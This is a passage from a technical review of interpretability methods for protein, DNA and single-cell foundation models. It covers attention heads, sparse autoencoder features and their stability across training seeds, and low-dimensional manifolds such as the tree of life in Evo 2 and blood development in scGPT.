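A head is a good unit when the behaviour depends on moving particular information between positions and only a few heads move it. The contact heads in RumiFold meet this standard fairly well, because their weights match something laboratories can measure, and removing them damages answers about distance without affecting how the model names residues. The methionine prediction in the smallest ESM-2 is another good case, because most of layer 6's effect came from one head. In larger models that spread contacts over many heads, naming a single head would leave out most of the explanation.

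A head's role may survive retraining even when its position doesn't. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) found that heads that attend to the previous token formed at similar points in training across copies of a Pythia language model, but their positions varied. In the 14-million-parameter model, they tended to appear in layer 3 or 4. An explanation that specifies a head's role and approximate depth is therefore more likely to survive retraining than one that specifies "head 8 of layer 6". Bali and colleagues found low stability in the middle layers of GPT-like models when they searched for matches only within the same layer, which is a reason for caution about depth too.

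Lu and colleagues found ten heads that tracked contacts in all eight trained versions they examined. Five of these came from the same line of training, and all eight started from the same frozen copy of Qwen. The agreement shows that training for this task tends to reuse the same parts of Qwen, but it gives little evidence about whether a newly trained base model would have matching heads.

Networks inferred from attention can vary even without retraining. Kendiukhov built networks from scGPT's attention weights by keeping the 100 strongest links from each gene, then repeated this with different seeds, which appear to have changed only the sample of cells. With 200 cells, 54% to 57% of the links found in either of two networks appeared in both. With 1,000 cells, the share fell to about 30%. Choosing links at random would give roughly 3%, so the networks overlapped far more than expected by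 chance, but a particular link could easily be missing from a network built from another sample.

Some heads are better understood as serving several functions. Seven of the ten shared contact heads in RumiFold had a different role in the original Qwen, where they attended from a word or part of a word to an earlier copy of it in the text. The number expected by chance was 0.4. Lu and colleagues suggest that training repurposed a mechanism for finding matching tokens into one for finding residues in contact. *Induction Meets Biology* classified 99 of the 149 heads in the repeat-detection circuit of the protein model ESM-3 by their attention to fixed distances and 43 by a preference for certain amino acids. Both are general operations that could serve many other tasks. Removing such a head disrupts every function that uses it. To separate those functions, researchers have to intervene on something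 smaller than a head, such as one direction in its output.

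## Sparse features

Researchers can use a sparse autoencoder to find directions in activation space that represent properties, without choosing those properties in advance. The method assumes superposition, in which a network represents more properties than it has neurons by giving each property its own direction.

### Superposition

A neuron here is one of the numbers in an activation. If each neuron stood for one property, a layer of the smallest ESM-2 could represent only 320 of them. Superposition gets around this limit. Suppose an activation has only two numbers but has to represent three properties of a residue, whose directions are 120 degrees apart:

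- binds zinc: (1, 0)
- lies in a helix: (−0.5, 0.87)
- faces a membrane: (−0.5, −0.87)

A residue that binds zinc with strength 2 has the activation (2, 0). Its dot products with the three directions are 2, −1 and −1, and setting the negative values to zero gives the correct strengths of 2, 0 and 0. Neither neuron has a clear meaning alone. The first, for example, rises with zinc binding and falls with the other two properties.

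The scheme works less well when several properties are present at once. A residue that binds zinc and lies in a helix, with both properties at strength 2, has the activation (1, 1.73). The dot products are 1, 1 and −2, so both strengths appear to be half their true value. A network can therefore rely on superposition only if few properties are active at once. This interference is milder in 320 dimensions, where thousands of directions can be nearly perpendicular.

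### The autoencoder and its loss

A sparse autoencoder converts an activation *h* into a long list of strengths *z*, then tries to rebuild the activation from them:

z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

The columns of W_dec are the directions in the dictionary, and b_enc and b_dec are constants. In the original design, σ is the ReLU function, which sets negative values to zero. Training minimises

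loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σᵢ |zᵢ|

where the first term is the reconstruction error and the second penalises active features. A larger λ gives fewer active features and a worse reconstruction. TopK autoencoders replace the penalty with a rule that keeps only the *k* largest strengths.

Suppose λ is 0.1 and the dictionary contains the three directions above. The strengths (2, 0, 0) reconstruct the activation (2, 0) exactly, so the total loss is just the penalty, 0.2. Reducing the first strength to 1.95 lowers the total loss to 0.1975, so the penalty makes the autoencoder underestimate strengths slightly.

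The penalty can also change which features the autoencoder learns. For the residue that binds zinc and lies in a helix, the strengths (2, 2, 0) reconstruct the activation perfectly, with a penalty of 0.4. A dictionary with an extra direction at (0.5, 0.87) could reconstruct the same activation from one feature of strength 2, with a penalty of 0.2. If the two properties often occur together in the training proteins, the autoencoder may therefore learn a single "zinc-binding helix" feature, even though the network represents them separately.

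### How a feature gets its name

The autoencoder produces directions without names. Simon and Zou (2024), in *InterPLM*, named features by comparing them with annotations in Swiss-Prot, the expert-reviewed part of the protein database UniProt. They trained autoencoders on all six layers of the smallest ESM-2, with 10,240 features per layer, and proceeded roughly as follows:

1. Record each feature's strength at every residue of 50,000 proteins and divide it by the feature's maximum.
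2. Call the feature active wherever it exceeds a threshold, and try five thresholds from 0 to 0.8.
3. Compare the active residues with each of 433 annotations, such as binding sites and domains.
4. Calculate precision, the share of active residues that carry the annotation, and recall, the share of annotated domains with at least one active residue.
5. Combine them as F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), and accept the match if F1 exceeds 0.5 in both halves of the data.

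A feature's F1 score depends heavily on how recall is defined. One feature is active at two conserved positions in the tyrosine recombinase domain, an enzyme domain hundreds of residues long. Its precision is perfect, but it covers only 1.1% of the annotated residues, which would give an F1 of about 0.02 if recall is measured over residues. Measuring recall over domains instead raises its F1 to 1. That seems fair, because the feature does identify the domain, but the name "tyrosine recombinase" is much broader than the two positions where the feature is active.

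A fixed F1 threshold can also be too easy to pass. If a share π of the examples has some property, a feature that is always active scores 2π / (1 + π). That is 0.67 for a property found in half of all examples, even though the feature carries no information about it. Haque, Turnbull and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Antibody Language Models Using SAEs*, avoided this problem by requiring each feature to beat the always-active score by 0.2.

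Swiss-Prot annotations matched fewer than 20% of ESM-2's features overall, so Simon and Zou also had the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet write descriptions. To test the descriptions, they had Claude use them to predict each feature's peak activation in new proteins. The median correlation with the true values was 0.72 across 1,200 features. But Claude also received the new proteins' database entries, so its accuracy may not be due entirely to the descriptions. The test also didn't measure whether Claude could predict where in a protein a feature is active.

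A statistically significant label can still be a poor description. Setlur and colleagues trained classifiers to predict where a feature is active from the shape of the protein's backbone and some information about its amino acids. In layer 4, the association was significant for 93% of features. But on new proteins, 82% of those features scored below 0.3 on a measure where 1 is perfect and random guessing gives about 0.01. Only 6% scored above 0.6. Most of the labels were far better than chance but too weak to predict reliably where the feature would be active.

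### Features in protein models

Simon and Zou found up to 2,548 features per layer that matched a Swiss-Prot annotation, compared with at most 46 neurons. They consider this strong evidence of superposition. But the dictionary has 32 times as many features as the layer has neurons, so it has many more chances to match. In the best layers, 25% of features and 14% of neurons had matches. Features also matched a wider range of annotations, up to 143 compared with 15 for neurons. This is more persuasive, although having more candidates helps here too.

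Their control with random weights is more informative. They shuffled the values within each of ESM-2's weight tables and trained new autoencoders on the resulting model. Hundreds of the new features matched particular amino acids, but none matched a higher-level biological annotation. A feature for a kinase binding site therefore apparently depends on what ESM-2 learned, while a feature for glycine does not, because the identity of each residue is already in the input.

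Some apparent errors were gaps in Swiss-Prot. One feature was active in a protein that had no Swiss-Prot annotation for a Nudix box, a short motif found in a family of enzymes. The other proteins that strongly activated the feature did have this annotation, and another database, InterPro, lists a Nudix motif for the unannotated protein. The feature predicted the missing annotation, but biologists already knew about the motif.

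Features differ in how widely they apply. *InterPLM* describes three features that match one type of barrel-shaped membrane protein. One responds almost only to that type (F1 of 0.998), while the other two also respond to other barrels. *From Mechanistic Interpretability to Mechanistic Biology* similarly found that ESM-2 represents proteins with a mixture of generic and family-specific features. The paper also used linear classifiers on features to recover known sequence patterns that affect a protein's heat resistance and its location in the cell.

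Setlur and colleagues describe four features that share one InterPro label, an ATP-binding domain, but respond to different parts of it. By their measure, about 78% of the layer-4 features that shared a label differed in the backbone shapes that classifiers used to predict them. This figure may overstate the differences, because two weak classifiers can rely on different shapes through noise alone. That problem doesn't affect the four examples, whose classifiers all scored above 0.65.

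In *Interpretable enzyme function prediction via sparse autoencoder features of ESMC*, GPT-5 described 16,384 features of the largest ESMC model. The paper lists 3,096 of them as structural motifs and 2,984 as ligand-binding sites, but only 269 as sequence motifs. A classifier given only each protein's 64 most active features identified the correct enzyme subclass for 78.9% of test proteins, compared with 57.3% for a classifier based on strings of three residues and 80.5% for BLASTp, which searches for similar known proteins. Without a comparison with ESMC's raw activations, these results don't show that splitting the activations into features helped.

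Accuracy across many features does not show that each feature's name is accurate. For example, the feature that best distinguished hydrolases, a large class of enzymes, has a description that fits their chemistry well, but the feature removes at most about 5% of the uncertainty about whether a protein in the benchmark is a hydrolase.

### Steering protein models

Simon and Zou tested whether three features for repeating glycines, which occur at every third position in collagen, affect ESM-2's predictions. They gave the model a short sequence with one glycine and a hidden residue three places later, then raised the features at the glycine only. To avoid other changes, they added back the part of the activation that the autoencoder had not reconstructed. The predicted probability of glycine rose at the hidden position, and more weakly at later repeats in longer sequences. Raising three features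 for glycine in general affected only the position where they were raised.

This is good evidence that the repeat features carry information about spacing, but it covers three features and an unusually simple pattern. Setlur and colleagues removed 200 features and measured the change in ESM-2's predicted contacts. For many of these features, removal changed the predicted geometry more than it did for control features with similar activity. The direction of the effect is unclear for their main example, because the text describes fewer contacts at middle distances and a figure caption describes more.

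Features that match a concept don't always control it. Haque and colleagues studied p-IgGen, a language model that generates antibody sequences. Its TopK features closely matched concepts such as the gene segment an antibody came from, but steering with them did not reliably produce antibodies of that type. Features from ordered autoencoders were better for steering, but their activity was harder to interpret. An ordered autoencoder is trained to reconstruct the activation as well as it can from the first feature alone, then from the first two, and so on, which pushes broad features to the front. The ordered dictionaries were also a quarter of the size of the TopK ones and were trained on far fewer sequences, so the ordering may not be the only reason for the difference.

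### Features in single-cell models

In single-cell models, researchers usually name a feature after the genes that activate it. In *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic*, Kendiukhov (2026) did this for every layer of Geneformer and scGPT. He trained a TopK autoencoder on each layer, took the 20 genes on which each feature was most active, and tested them for enrichment in five databases. The atlas has 82,525 features for Geneformer and 24,527 for scGPT. In each Geneformer layer, 45% to 59% of features had at least one significant label, compared with 29% to 34% in each scGPT layer.

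Kendiukhov concludes that Geneformer represents at least 82,525 concepts in 1,152 dimensions. But this total adds up the features in 18 separate dictionaries, so the same concept could be counted 18 times, and he chose the size of each dictionary himself. He also reports that 99.8% of Geneformer's features don't align with any of the main axes along which its activations vary. Since he compared about 4,600 features per layer with only 50 axes, one match for every axis would still have left 99% unmatched.

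The atlas includes no model with random weights and no control for gene expression, so it is unclear how many labels depend on anything Geneformer learned. A Geneformer with random weights would still receive real lists of genes, in which genes from the same pathway often appear together. *Dissecting and Steering Cell Identity in a Single-Cell Foundation Model* provides a partial baseline for another model, AIDO.Cell. About 64% of AIDO.Cell's features had a significant label, compared with about 34% of its raw activations.

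Claye, Marschall and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Interpretable Biological Concepts in Single-cell RNA-seq Foundation Models*, tested names more directly. They worked with scGPT and with scVI, a smaller network that isn't a transformer. For a cell *x* in which a feature is active, they found the most similar cell *x′* in which it is inactive. They then copied the expression of one gene at a time from *x′* into *x* and measured how much the feature's strength fell:

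scoreᵍ = z(x) − z(x with gene *g* from x′)

The usual method compares average expression in cells with and without the feature, but it also picks up genes that merely correlate with the feature. Claye and colleagues used deletion curves to confirm that their scores more precisely identified the genes that affect a feature.

An immunologist examined 20 features and 20 neurons from each model without knowing which were which. The immunologist found the features easier to interpret, but nearly half of the features remained unnamed after both the immunologist's review and pathway enrichment. One expert and 20 features per model are too few to estimate that fraction precisely. Still, this test is better evidence than a count of significant labels, because the immunologist could decline to name a feature.

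With real cells, nobody knows which features an autoencoder should find. Schuster (2024) therefore used simulated data in *Can sparse autoencoders make sense of gene expression latent variable models?* to study when autoencoders recover the variables that generated the data. In models trained on real cells, some features may reflect how a laboratory processed the cells. *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable Features in Single-Cell Foundation Models* found both biological and technical signals in scGPT, scFoundation and Geneformer, and reduced the technical effects by intervening on features.

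### Interventions and CRISPRi tests

Kendiukhov removed 50 labelled features from layer 11 of Geneformer, one at a time. The predictions changed more for genes that matched the feature's label than for other genes, by a median factor of 2.36. Some difference is almost guaranteed, because the labels came from the genes on which a feature was most active, and removing a feature directly changes the activation only where that feature is active. A stronger test would compare each feature with others that are equally active on the same genes. In scGPT the median factor was 0.98, which is almost no difference, but the inputs gave every gene the same expression value, so this isn't a fair test either.

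Researchers have tried steering in other models. In AIDO.Cell, steering with a combination of features moved CD4+ T cells towards the predicted profile of CD8+ T cells. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Causal, Lineage-Specific Context Features in Chromatin Foundation Models* identifies features in EpiBERT, which models how open DNA is, that distinguish cells grown in a laboratory from cells in tissue. The number of such features rose from 57 in an early layer to 215 in a late one. Steering with them closed 11.2% of the gap between predictions for the two conditions, 4.5 times as much as a random control. The features therefore affect the predictions, but most of the difference between the conditions must depend on something else.

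None of these interventions shows that a feature corresponds to a cause in the cell. Kendiukhov looked for evidence of this in CRISPRi data from K562 cells. For each of 48 transcription factors with known target genes, he ran Geneformer on 20 cells in which that factor had been silenced and found the features whose activity changed. If Geneformer represented regulation, those features should be most active on the factor's targets, but this was true for only 3 of the 48 factors.

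To check whether the autoencoder had seen too few kinds of cell, he trained others on a mixture of K562 cells and cells from immune tissue, kidney and lung. At the best of four layers, 5 of 48 factors passed the test. None of these was among the original three, as expected if most of the successes were due to chance. If 5% of unrelated factors pass the test, two or three out of 48 will pass by chance.

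He concludes that the limit lies in Geneformer, not in the autoencoders. The results provide almost no evidence of features for specific regulatory targets, but they are weak evidence that none exist, because only 2.5 features on average responded to each silenced gene and the catalogue of known targets is incomplete. Both versions also used the same dictionary size and the same small samples of silenced cells. Adding an artificial regulatory signal to the activations would help check whether this test can detect one.

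### Do the same features return?

Naming a feature is of limited use if the feature appears in only one training run. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders on language models, changing only the starting weights between runs. They counted a feature as shared if its encoder weights and its dictionary direction both matched those of the same feature in the other autoencoder, each with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Two autoencoders trained on Llama 3 8B, with 131,000 features each, shared only 30% of them. Two trained on the much smaller Pythia 160M, with about 33,000 features each, shared 42%. Even with nine autoencoders, about 35% of the features in each had no match in any of the other eight.

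Sparse features have no single stability rate. Gerasimov and colleagues found an average reappearance rate of 0.75 for GPT-2, but individual features varied widely. About 52% returned in at least 95% of retrainings, about 10% returned in at most 5%, and more than a third fell in between. Their rate is higher partly because they compared only directions, but the studies also used different language models, layers and amounts of training.

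The type of autoencoder matters too. Gerasimov and colleagues compared several on the same layer of GPT-2:

| Type | Average active features | Variance explained | Stable features (at least 95% of retrainings) | Unstable features (at most 5%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| Hierarchical TopK, trained for several values of *k* at once | 64 | 87.6% | 71.6% | 2.8% |
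| JumpReLU, with a learned threshold for each feature | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |

Paulo and Belrose also found ReLU autoencoders more stable than TopK ones. Worse reconstruction doesn't fully explain the difference, because when both types explained about 86% of the variance, 76% of ReLU features were stable, compared with 62% of TopK features. However, ReLU needed 91 active features per token to reach that level, and TopK only 32. Longer training improves stability up to a point. In GPT-2, the share of unstable TopK features levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens.

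Stable features carried most of the information that GPT-2 used. Gerasimov and colleagues removed random groups of stable features and groups of unstable features. The unstable groups were four times as large, to allow for those features' lower activity. Removing the stable features damaged both the reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions much more. Descriptions of unstable features often mentioned word fragments or punctuation, while those of stable features more often mentioned phrases and broader meanings.

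An unstable feature can still have a convincing description. In one of Paulo and Belrose's autoencoders, a feature responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and this description scored 0.865 out of 1. The feature matched to it in another run had a different meaning, and the cosine similarity between the two was 0.10. Many unstable features lie in a region of activation space that other runs also recover, so a run that lacks a particular feature may still capture the same information.

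Both studies concern language models. Apparently no one has published a test that retrains sparse autoencoders on a biological model from several seeds and counts how many features recur. The closest evidence comes from Claye and colleagues, who trained autoencoders on two collections of immune cells and found some features in both. Their comparison changes the data as well as the starting weights, so it is a harder test but doesn't isolate the effect of the seed.

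Simon and Zou trained ReLU autoencoders with 10,240 features on ESM-2, and Setlur and colleagues trained autoencoders of the same type and size on the same layers of the same model. Anyone with both dictionaries could therefore make a first comparison of their directions without retraining anything. If the pattern in language models carries over, these ReLU features should be more stable than the TopK features that researchers have used for ESMC, Geneformer and scGPT.

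### Dictionary size

A feature in a small dictionary can split into several narrower features in a larger one. A general feature for barrel-shaped membrane proteins might become one feature for each family of barrels. The number of features therefore does not measure how many concepts a network contains. Paulo and Belrose found that larger dictionaries shared a smaller fraction of their features across seeds.

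Splitting can make an ablation misleading. Paulo and Belrose describe how a language model's feature for words that start with L can be inactive on "lion" because a narrower feature for "lion" takes its place. Similarly, a general barrel feature might be inactive on the best-known barrel family. Removing it would leave predictions for that family unchanged, and a researcher could wrongly conclude that ESM-2 doesn't use the barrel shape to make them.

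Enlarging a dictionary can also add features that are of little use. For scVI, whose activations have only 50 dimensions, Claye and colleagues found that when the dictionary reached 2,000 features, more features were never active and each feature had fewer important genes. They settled on 500 features. Reporting a result at two or three dictionary sizes would show whether it depends on the size.

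### Making features more stable

One remedy for unstable features is to pool features from several autoencoders. Gerasimov and colleagues collected features from independently trained autoencoders, removed near-duplicates, and used the 16,384 most reproducible ones to start a new autoencoder. After brief training, it reconstructed activations almost as well as an ordinary one and had far fewer unstable features. This stability is expected because the method selects for it. Building two pools from separate groups of autoencoders would be a better test. Further training made some features less reproducible, which suggests that unstable directions help with reconstruction.

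Archetypal autoencoders tie each direction to representative examples from the data. They had seemed very stable across runs, but *Ablating Archetypes* (2026) traces this to shared starting weights. The dictionaries were identical before training, so their agreement afterward shows only that training preserved it. Ordinary TopK autoencoders started far apart and moved closer together, which is better evidence that the data determine the features.

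The same problem may affect other comparisons. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) matched only 1.1% to 3.9% of features between autoencoders trained on the same language model from different seeds, but 50% to 80% between autoencoders trained on a model and on a lightly pruned copy (one with some weights removed). Autoencoders trained on different versions of a model should not agree more than autoencoders trained on the same version. Both autoencoders in the pruning comparison appear to have used seed 0, so their shared starting weights could explain much of the agreement. Anyone comparing Geneformer before and after fine-tuning should therefore use different seeds for the two autoencoders, or at least measure how much they agree before training.

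Other remedies change the autoencoder's training. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) argues mathematically that standard autoencoders are unstable, and proposes a modified TopK version that is more stable and has lower reconstruction error. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) explores regularising the autoencoder's weights.

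Researchers may also be able to identify unstable features without retraining the autoencoder. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) predicts stability from six statistics of a single training run, the most useful being how crowded a feature's neighbourhood is. A classifier trained on a small Pythia model worked nearly as well on larger Pythia models as classifiers trained on those models directly, and it transferred to GPT-2 after adjustment. Researchers would still need to retrain at least one autoencoder several times for ESM-2 or Geneformer, to check that the same statistics predict stability there.

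## Manifolds and subspaces

A sparse feature that does not reappear after retraining may be one of several ways to describe a region of activation space that does reappear. If so, the region is a more stable unit of explanation than any single feature in it.

### Directions, subspaces and curves

A subspace contains every point that a set of directions can reach through scaling and addition. One direction gives a line and two give a plane. A subspace is always flat, but a manifold can curve. A manifold's intrinsic dimension is the number of coordinates needed to identify a point on it, which can be smaller than the dimension of the subspace that contains it. A circle has an intrinsic dimension of 1, because one angle identifies each point, but a subspace needs two dimensions to contain it.

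Some biological quantities vary continuously. A stem cell that becomes a red blood cell passes through many intermediate states, losing stem-cell gene activity early and gaining haemoglobin later. If a network's activations follow these changes, they trace a path that bends. A single direction would be enough to describe the path only if it were straight. Clusters would describe the cells better if they fell into separate groups with few in between.

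Evolutionary distance is also continuous, but it is defined between pairs of species, and the distances together describe a branching tree. A tree isn't strictly a manifold where it forks. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) admit that the word "manifold" is partly a convention and partly a hope, and use it for any curved, low-dimensional structure on which activations seem to lie.

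### One plane, two dictionaries

Suppose a sparse autoencoder learns three directions in a plane, at 0, 120 and 240 degrees. Strengths can't be negative, so three is the smallest number of directions that can reach every point in the plane. A second autoencoder, trained from another seed, learns the same arrangement rotated by 60 degrees:

| | 60° | 180° | 300° |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0°** | 0.5 | −1 | 0.5 |
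| **120°** | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| **240°** | −1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The table gives the cosine similarity between each direction in the first dictionary (rows) and each in the second (columns). Each feature's best match is 0.5, below the usual threshold of 0.7, so all three features have a reappearance rate of zero. But both dictionaries span the same plane, so the principal angles between their subspaces are zero.

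The dictionary that training produces can depend on the data. The first dictionary reconstructs the activation (2, 0) from one feature of strength 2, while the second needs two features of strength 2, at 60 and 300 degrees. If most activations lie close to the first dictionary's directions, that dictionary has a lower sparsity penalty, and training with other seeds should produce it too. If the activations are spread evenly around a circle, both dictionaries have the same average loss, and the result depends only on the seed.

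A rotation of 60 degrees is the worst case. If each run rotated the three directions by a random amount, the best match would be within 45.6 degrees, and so pass the threshold, about 76% of the time.

### Unstable features in a reproducible subspace

Gerasimov and colleagues found evidence of this pattern in the GPT-2 autoencoders they trained from 96 seeds. The directions of unstable features occupied about 59% to 65% of the total dimensions, measured by effective dimension, compared with 80% for stable features. The leading directions of the unstable features in one run also accounted for the unstable features in other runs almost as well as for those in the same run.

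Subspaces that large overlap substantially by chance, so the overlap alone is weak evidence. Stronger evidence comes from a classifier trained on one run to separate unstable features from the rest by their directions. It did about as well on other runs, with F1 scores of roughly 0.7. Calling every feature unstable would score about 0.2 if the test kept the natural proportion of unstable features. Unstable features therefore tend to lie in similar regions across seeds.

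Gerasimov and colleagues also built artificial data with 100 known features in 32 dimensions, 20 of which shared a single plane. Autoencoders recovered the other 80 almost perfectly from every seed, but the features in the plane had a reappearance rate of only about 0.25. Rotation within the plane can't fully explain this, since even three evenly spaced directions would give a much higher rate. The learned features probably also included directions from outside the plane. The experiment shows that sharing a low-dimensional region is enough to make features unstable, though Gerasimov and colleagues don't claim this explains every unstable feature in GPT-2.

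Bhalla and colleagues reach a similar explanation from theory. If a concept occupies a manifold, several sets of directions can describe it equally well, so dictionaries trained from different seeds can differ and be equally valid. A researcher whose "zinc-binding" feature did not reappear with a new seed would then have to give up the claim that zinc binding has its own direction, even if the new features span the same region.

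### Curves cut into features

Bhalla and colleagues describe two ways in which an autoencoder can represent a manifold. It captures the manifold if a small, fixed group of features *S* reconstructs every point *x* on it to within an error ε:

‖x − Σ zᵢ(x)dᵢ‖ ≤ ε, summed over the features *i* in *S*

where zᵢ(x) is the strength of feature *i* and dᵢ its direction. The size of *S* can't exceed the dimension of the subspace that contains the manifold. Alternatively, the autoencoder can tile the manifold, with different features active on different stretches of it.

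Five types of autoencoder were tested on Llama 3.1 8B, a language model in which concepts such as years, colours and temperatures form curves, and none captured the curves compactly. Adding features kept improving the reconstruction well past the number of dimensions that the curve occupied. On the curve for years, many features responded to the last digit and so were active once every ten years, while others responded to the decade.

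An autoencoder trained on developing blood cells might similarly divide a continuous path into "early", "middle" and "late" features. The boundaries could move with the random seed or dictionary size, and a researcher might mistake the "middle" feature for a distinct cell type.

Features that tile the same curve don't necessarily point in similar directions, so cosine similarity is a poor way to group them. Bhalla and colleagues had more success with a model of which features are active together:

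p(s) ∝ exp(Σ Jᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ + Σ hᵢsᵢ)

Here sᵢ is 1 if feature *i* is active and −1 otherwise. hᵢ accounts for how often the feature is active, and Jᵢⱼ for how strongly features *i* and *j* tend to occur together or exclude each other, given the other features. Features that cover neighbouring stretches of a curve often exclude each other, which gives a strongly negative J. The method separated features for colours, days and temperatures, although this comparison used only three features for each. It also found an unexpected group of features related to measurement error in scientific texts. The method is not specific to language, so researchers could try it on the existing dictionaries for Geneformer or ESM-2.

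### The tree of life in Evo 2

The best-known biological example is in Goodfire's *Finding the Tree of Life in Evo 2* (2025). The study took more than 2,400 species of bacteria and compared Evo 2's activations with a reference tree, in which the distance between two species reflects the differences in 120 marker genes:

1. Pick random stretches of 4,000 letters from each genome, covering about 5% of it. Random stretches prevent similar activations from simply reflecting copies of the same gene.
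2. Run Evo 2 and average the activations in layer 24 over the last 2,000 letters of every stretch, giving one vector per species.
3. Link each species to its 27 nearest neighbours, the smallest number that leaves no species cut off.
4. Measure the geodesic distance between two species, which is the length of the shortest path through these links.

Geodesic distance rose roughly in line with evolutionary distance, except for the largest distances. Most of those involved Mycoplasmatales, an order of bacteria with unusually small genomes and no cell walls.

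Goodfire then looked for a flat version of the same structure. They trained a linear map from the activations to ten dimensions so that the angles between species would match their evolutionary distances, and added a second loss term to preserve the original activations. The resulting subspace contained about 70% of the variance, and distances within it had a correlation of 0.98 with evolutionary distances.

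The 0.98 correlation was measured on the species used for training, where a high value is easier to reach than it seems. If each vector has 4,096 numbers, as in the 7-billion-parameter Evo 2, each species has more numbers than there are species in the training set. A linear map could then place those species almost anywhere in ten dimensions, although the second term limits this freedom. Goodfire's test on new species is more informative. They left out about 20 clades (groups descended from a common ancestor) at a time, and the correlation was still about 0.9. Refitting the map with the species names shuffled would show how much of the 0.98 comes from the fitting alone.

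The geometry could come from simple properties of the DNA. Goodfire predicted positions in the subspace from how often each string of up to four letters occurs in a genome, and the correlation was again about 0.9. There are only 340 such strings, and their frequencies are similar in related bacteria. Evo 2 may well track these frequencies to predict the next letter, in which case the subspace would be part of its computation but contain no further information about evolution. One could test this directly by fitting a ten-dimensional map to the 340 frequencies and checking whether it predicts distances for new clades as well as the activations do.

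A correlation between distances is also a weak test of a tree, because it can be high even if many closely related species are in the wrong order. Researchers could build a tree from the distances in the subspace and compare its branches with those of the reference tree.

### Independent evidence on the tree

*(Re)Finding A Phylogenetic Manifold In Evo2* (2026) describes an outside attempt to repeat the analysis, which took four and a half days during an AI safety training course. It used 2,458 bacterial species and the same layer. The trend was in the same direction, but much weaker:

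| Correlation with evolutionary distance | Goodfire | Reproduction |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine distance (rank correlation) | 0.80 | 0.105 |
| Geodesic distance | 0.78 | 0.379 |
| Distance in the ten-dimensional subspace | 0.98 | 0.504 |

The first two Goodfire figures come from the reproduction's write-up, which suggests that the choice of species explains much of the gap. The reproduction's species came from only three parts of a training dataset and may have covered the tree unevenly. This could weaken the first two correlations, but it explains the third less convincingly, because a linear map with that much freedom should be able to fit its own training species far better than 0.504. Incomplete training or a data-processing error seems more likely. The write-up also describes Goodfire's 0.98 as a score on held-out clades, but both subspace figures come from training species.

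Other models give mixed evidence. In *Uncovering the Genomic Manifold via Scalable Learning from the Global Microbiome*, Wu (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter DNA model, GenomeOcean, and found that its embeddings were low-dimensional and closely matched Evo 2's after a linear map. This suggests that the geometry doesn't depend on one training run, but the two models could agree because both track the same letter frequencies. *Sequence Modeling Is Not Evolutionary Reasoning* reports that protein language models consistently failed to recover evolutionary trees. The benchmark used to test them accompanied a rival model, Phyla, which its developers had trained on trees.

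### Blood development in scGPT

Kendiukhov (2026), in *Discovery of a Hematopoietic Manifold in scGPT*, looked for a similar structure in a single-cell model. An automated search tried dozens of hypotheses, which combined a few biological targets with different methods, before finding one that passed its tests. It concerned the development of blood cells from stem cells. He then extracted the structure in three stages:

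1. Take tables of weights from scGPT's attention heads and multiply a cell's data by them. The input appears to be the expression of 1,200 genes.
2. Train a linear adaptor that maps the result to ten dimensions. Its target is the number of developmental steps between two cell types, according to a curated list of stages.
3. Train a small classifier or regression on the ten dimensions for each task.

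On the original data, the order of cells along three branches matched their known developmental order, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.77. Kendiukhov then applied the trained adaptor, unchanged, to immune cells from seven other groups of donors, and predicted and known developmental distances had a correlation of 0.50. A separate set of lung cells failed his tests, with a correlation of 0.06 on branches left out of training.

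The map also preserved nearly all of each point's nearest neighbours, scoring 0.993 out of 1 on the seven groups. This score compares the ten dimensions with the data used to produce them, so a map with no biological meaning could also score high.

Kendiukhov presents the result as an algorithm that scGPT learned and that outperforms standard tools. It scored 0.439 at ordering cells by developmental depth, compared with 0.331 for Palantir, the next-best tool. But his adaptor learned from the curated stages that define developmental depth, while Palantir and several of the other tools did not. The 88 test splits also came from only 15 donors. A fairer comparison would train the same adaptor directly on gene expression.

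That comparison would also show whether scGPT is needed. The extracted algorithm multiplies each cell's data by a fixed table instead of running the cell through scGPT. If the table is invertible, this loses no information, so a linear adaptor could reach the same ten dimensions from a random table or from the raw expression values. Kendiukhov also applied the method to communication between cells, where it beat a simple two-component summary of the data by only 0.006. In both cases, the geometry might be mostly in the input.

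### The contribution of layer 2, head 5

Kendiukhov also tested the table from each of scGPT's 96 attention heads separately. The best was head 5 in layer 2. After he controlled for donor and tissue, its distances correlated at 0.634 with the developmental ones, about the same as for combinations of several heads (0.605 to 0.632). Replacing the full set of tables with this one didn't significantly worsen any of eight classification scores.

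This makes the head a strong candidate for further study, but its score is probably somewhat too high, because he chose it as the best of 96 heads using the same cells on which he reported the score. In a three-dimensional version of the map, the head scored 0.711 at separating two types of T cell, compared with 0.911 for a combination of heads, where 0.5 is chance. The table's usefulness also doesn't show that scGPT itself relies on the head. One way to test this would be to remove head 5 while scGPT predicts genes in developing blood cells, and compare the damage with that from removing other heads in layer 2.

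Describing the blood map may not require a curved manifold, since a flat plane accounted for 99% of the variance in the three-dimensional view. Curvature may also add little for Evo 2, where geodesic distance did no better than cosine distance (0.78 and 0.80, although these are different kinds of correlation). In both cases, the evidence for a low-dimensional subspace is stronger than the evidence that curvature matters.

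No other research group appears to have repeated the scGPT analysis. Kendiukhov reports similar results from five seeds, but these runs did not retrain scGPT, so nobody knows whether a retrained copy would have a comparable head.

### A screen of 141 hypotheses

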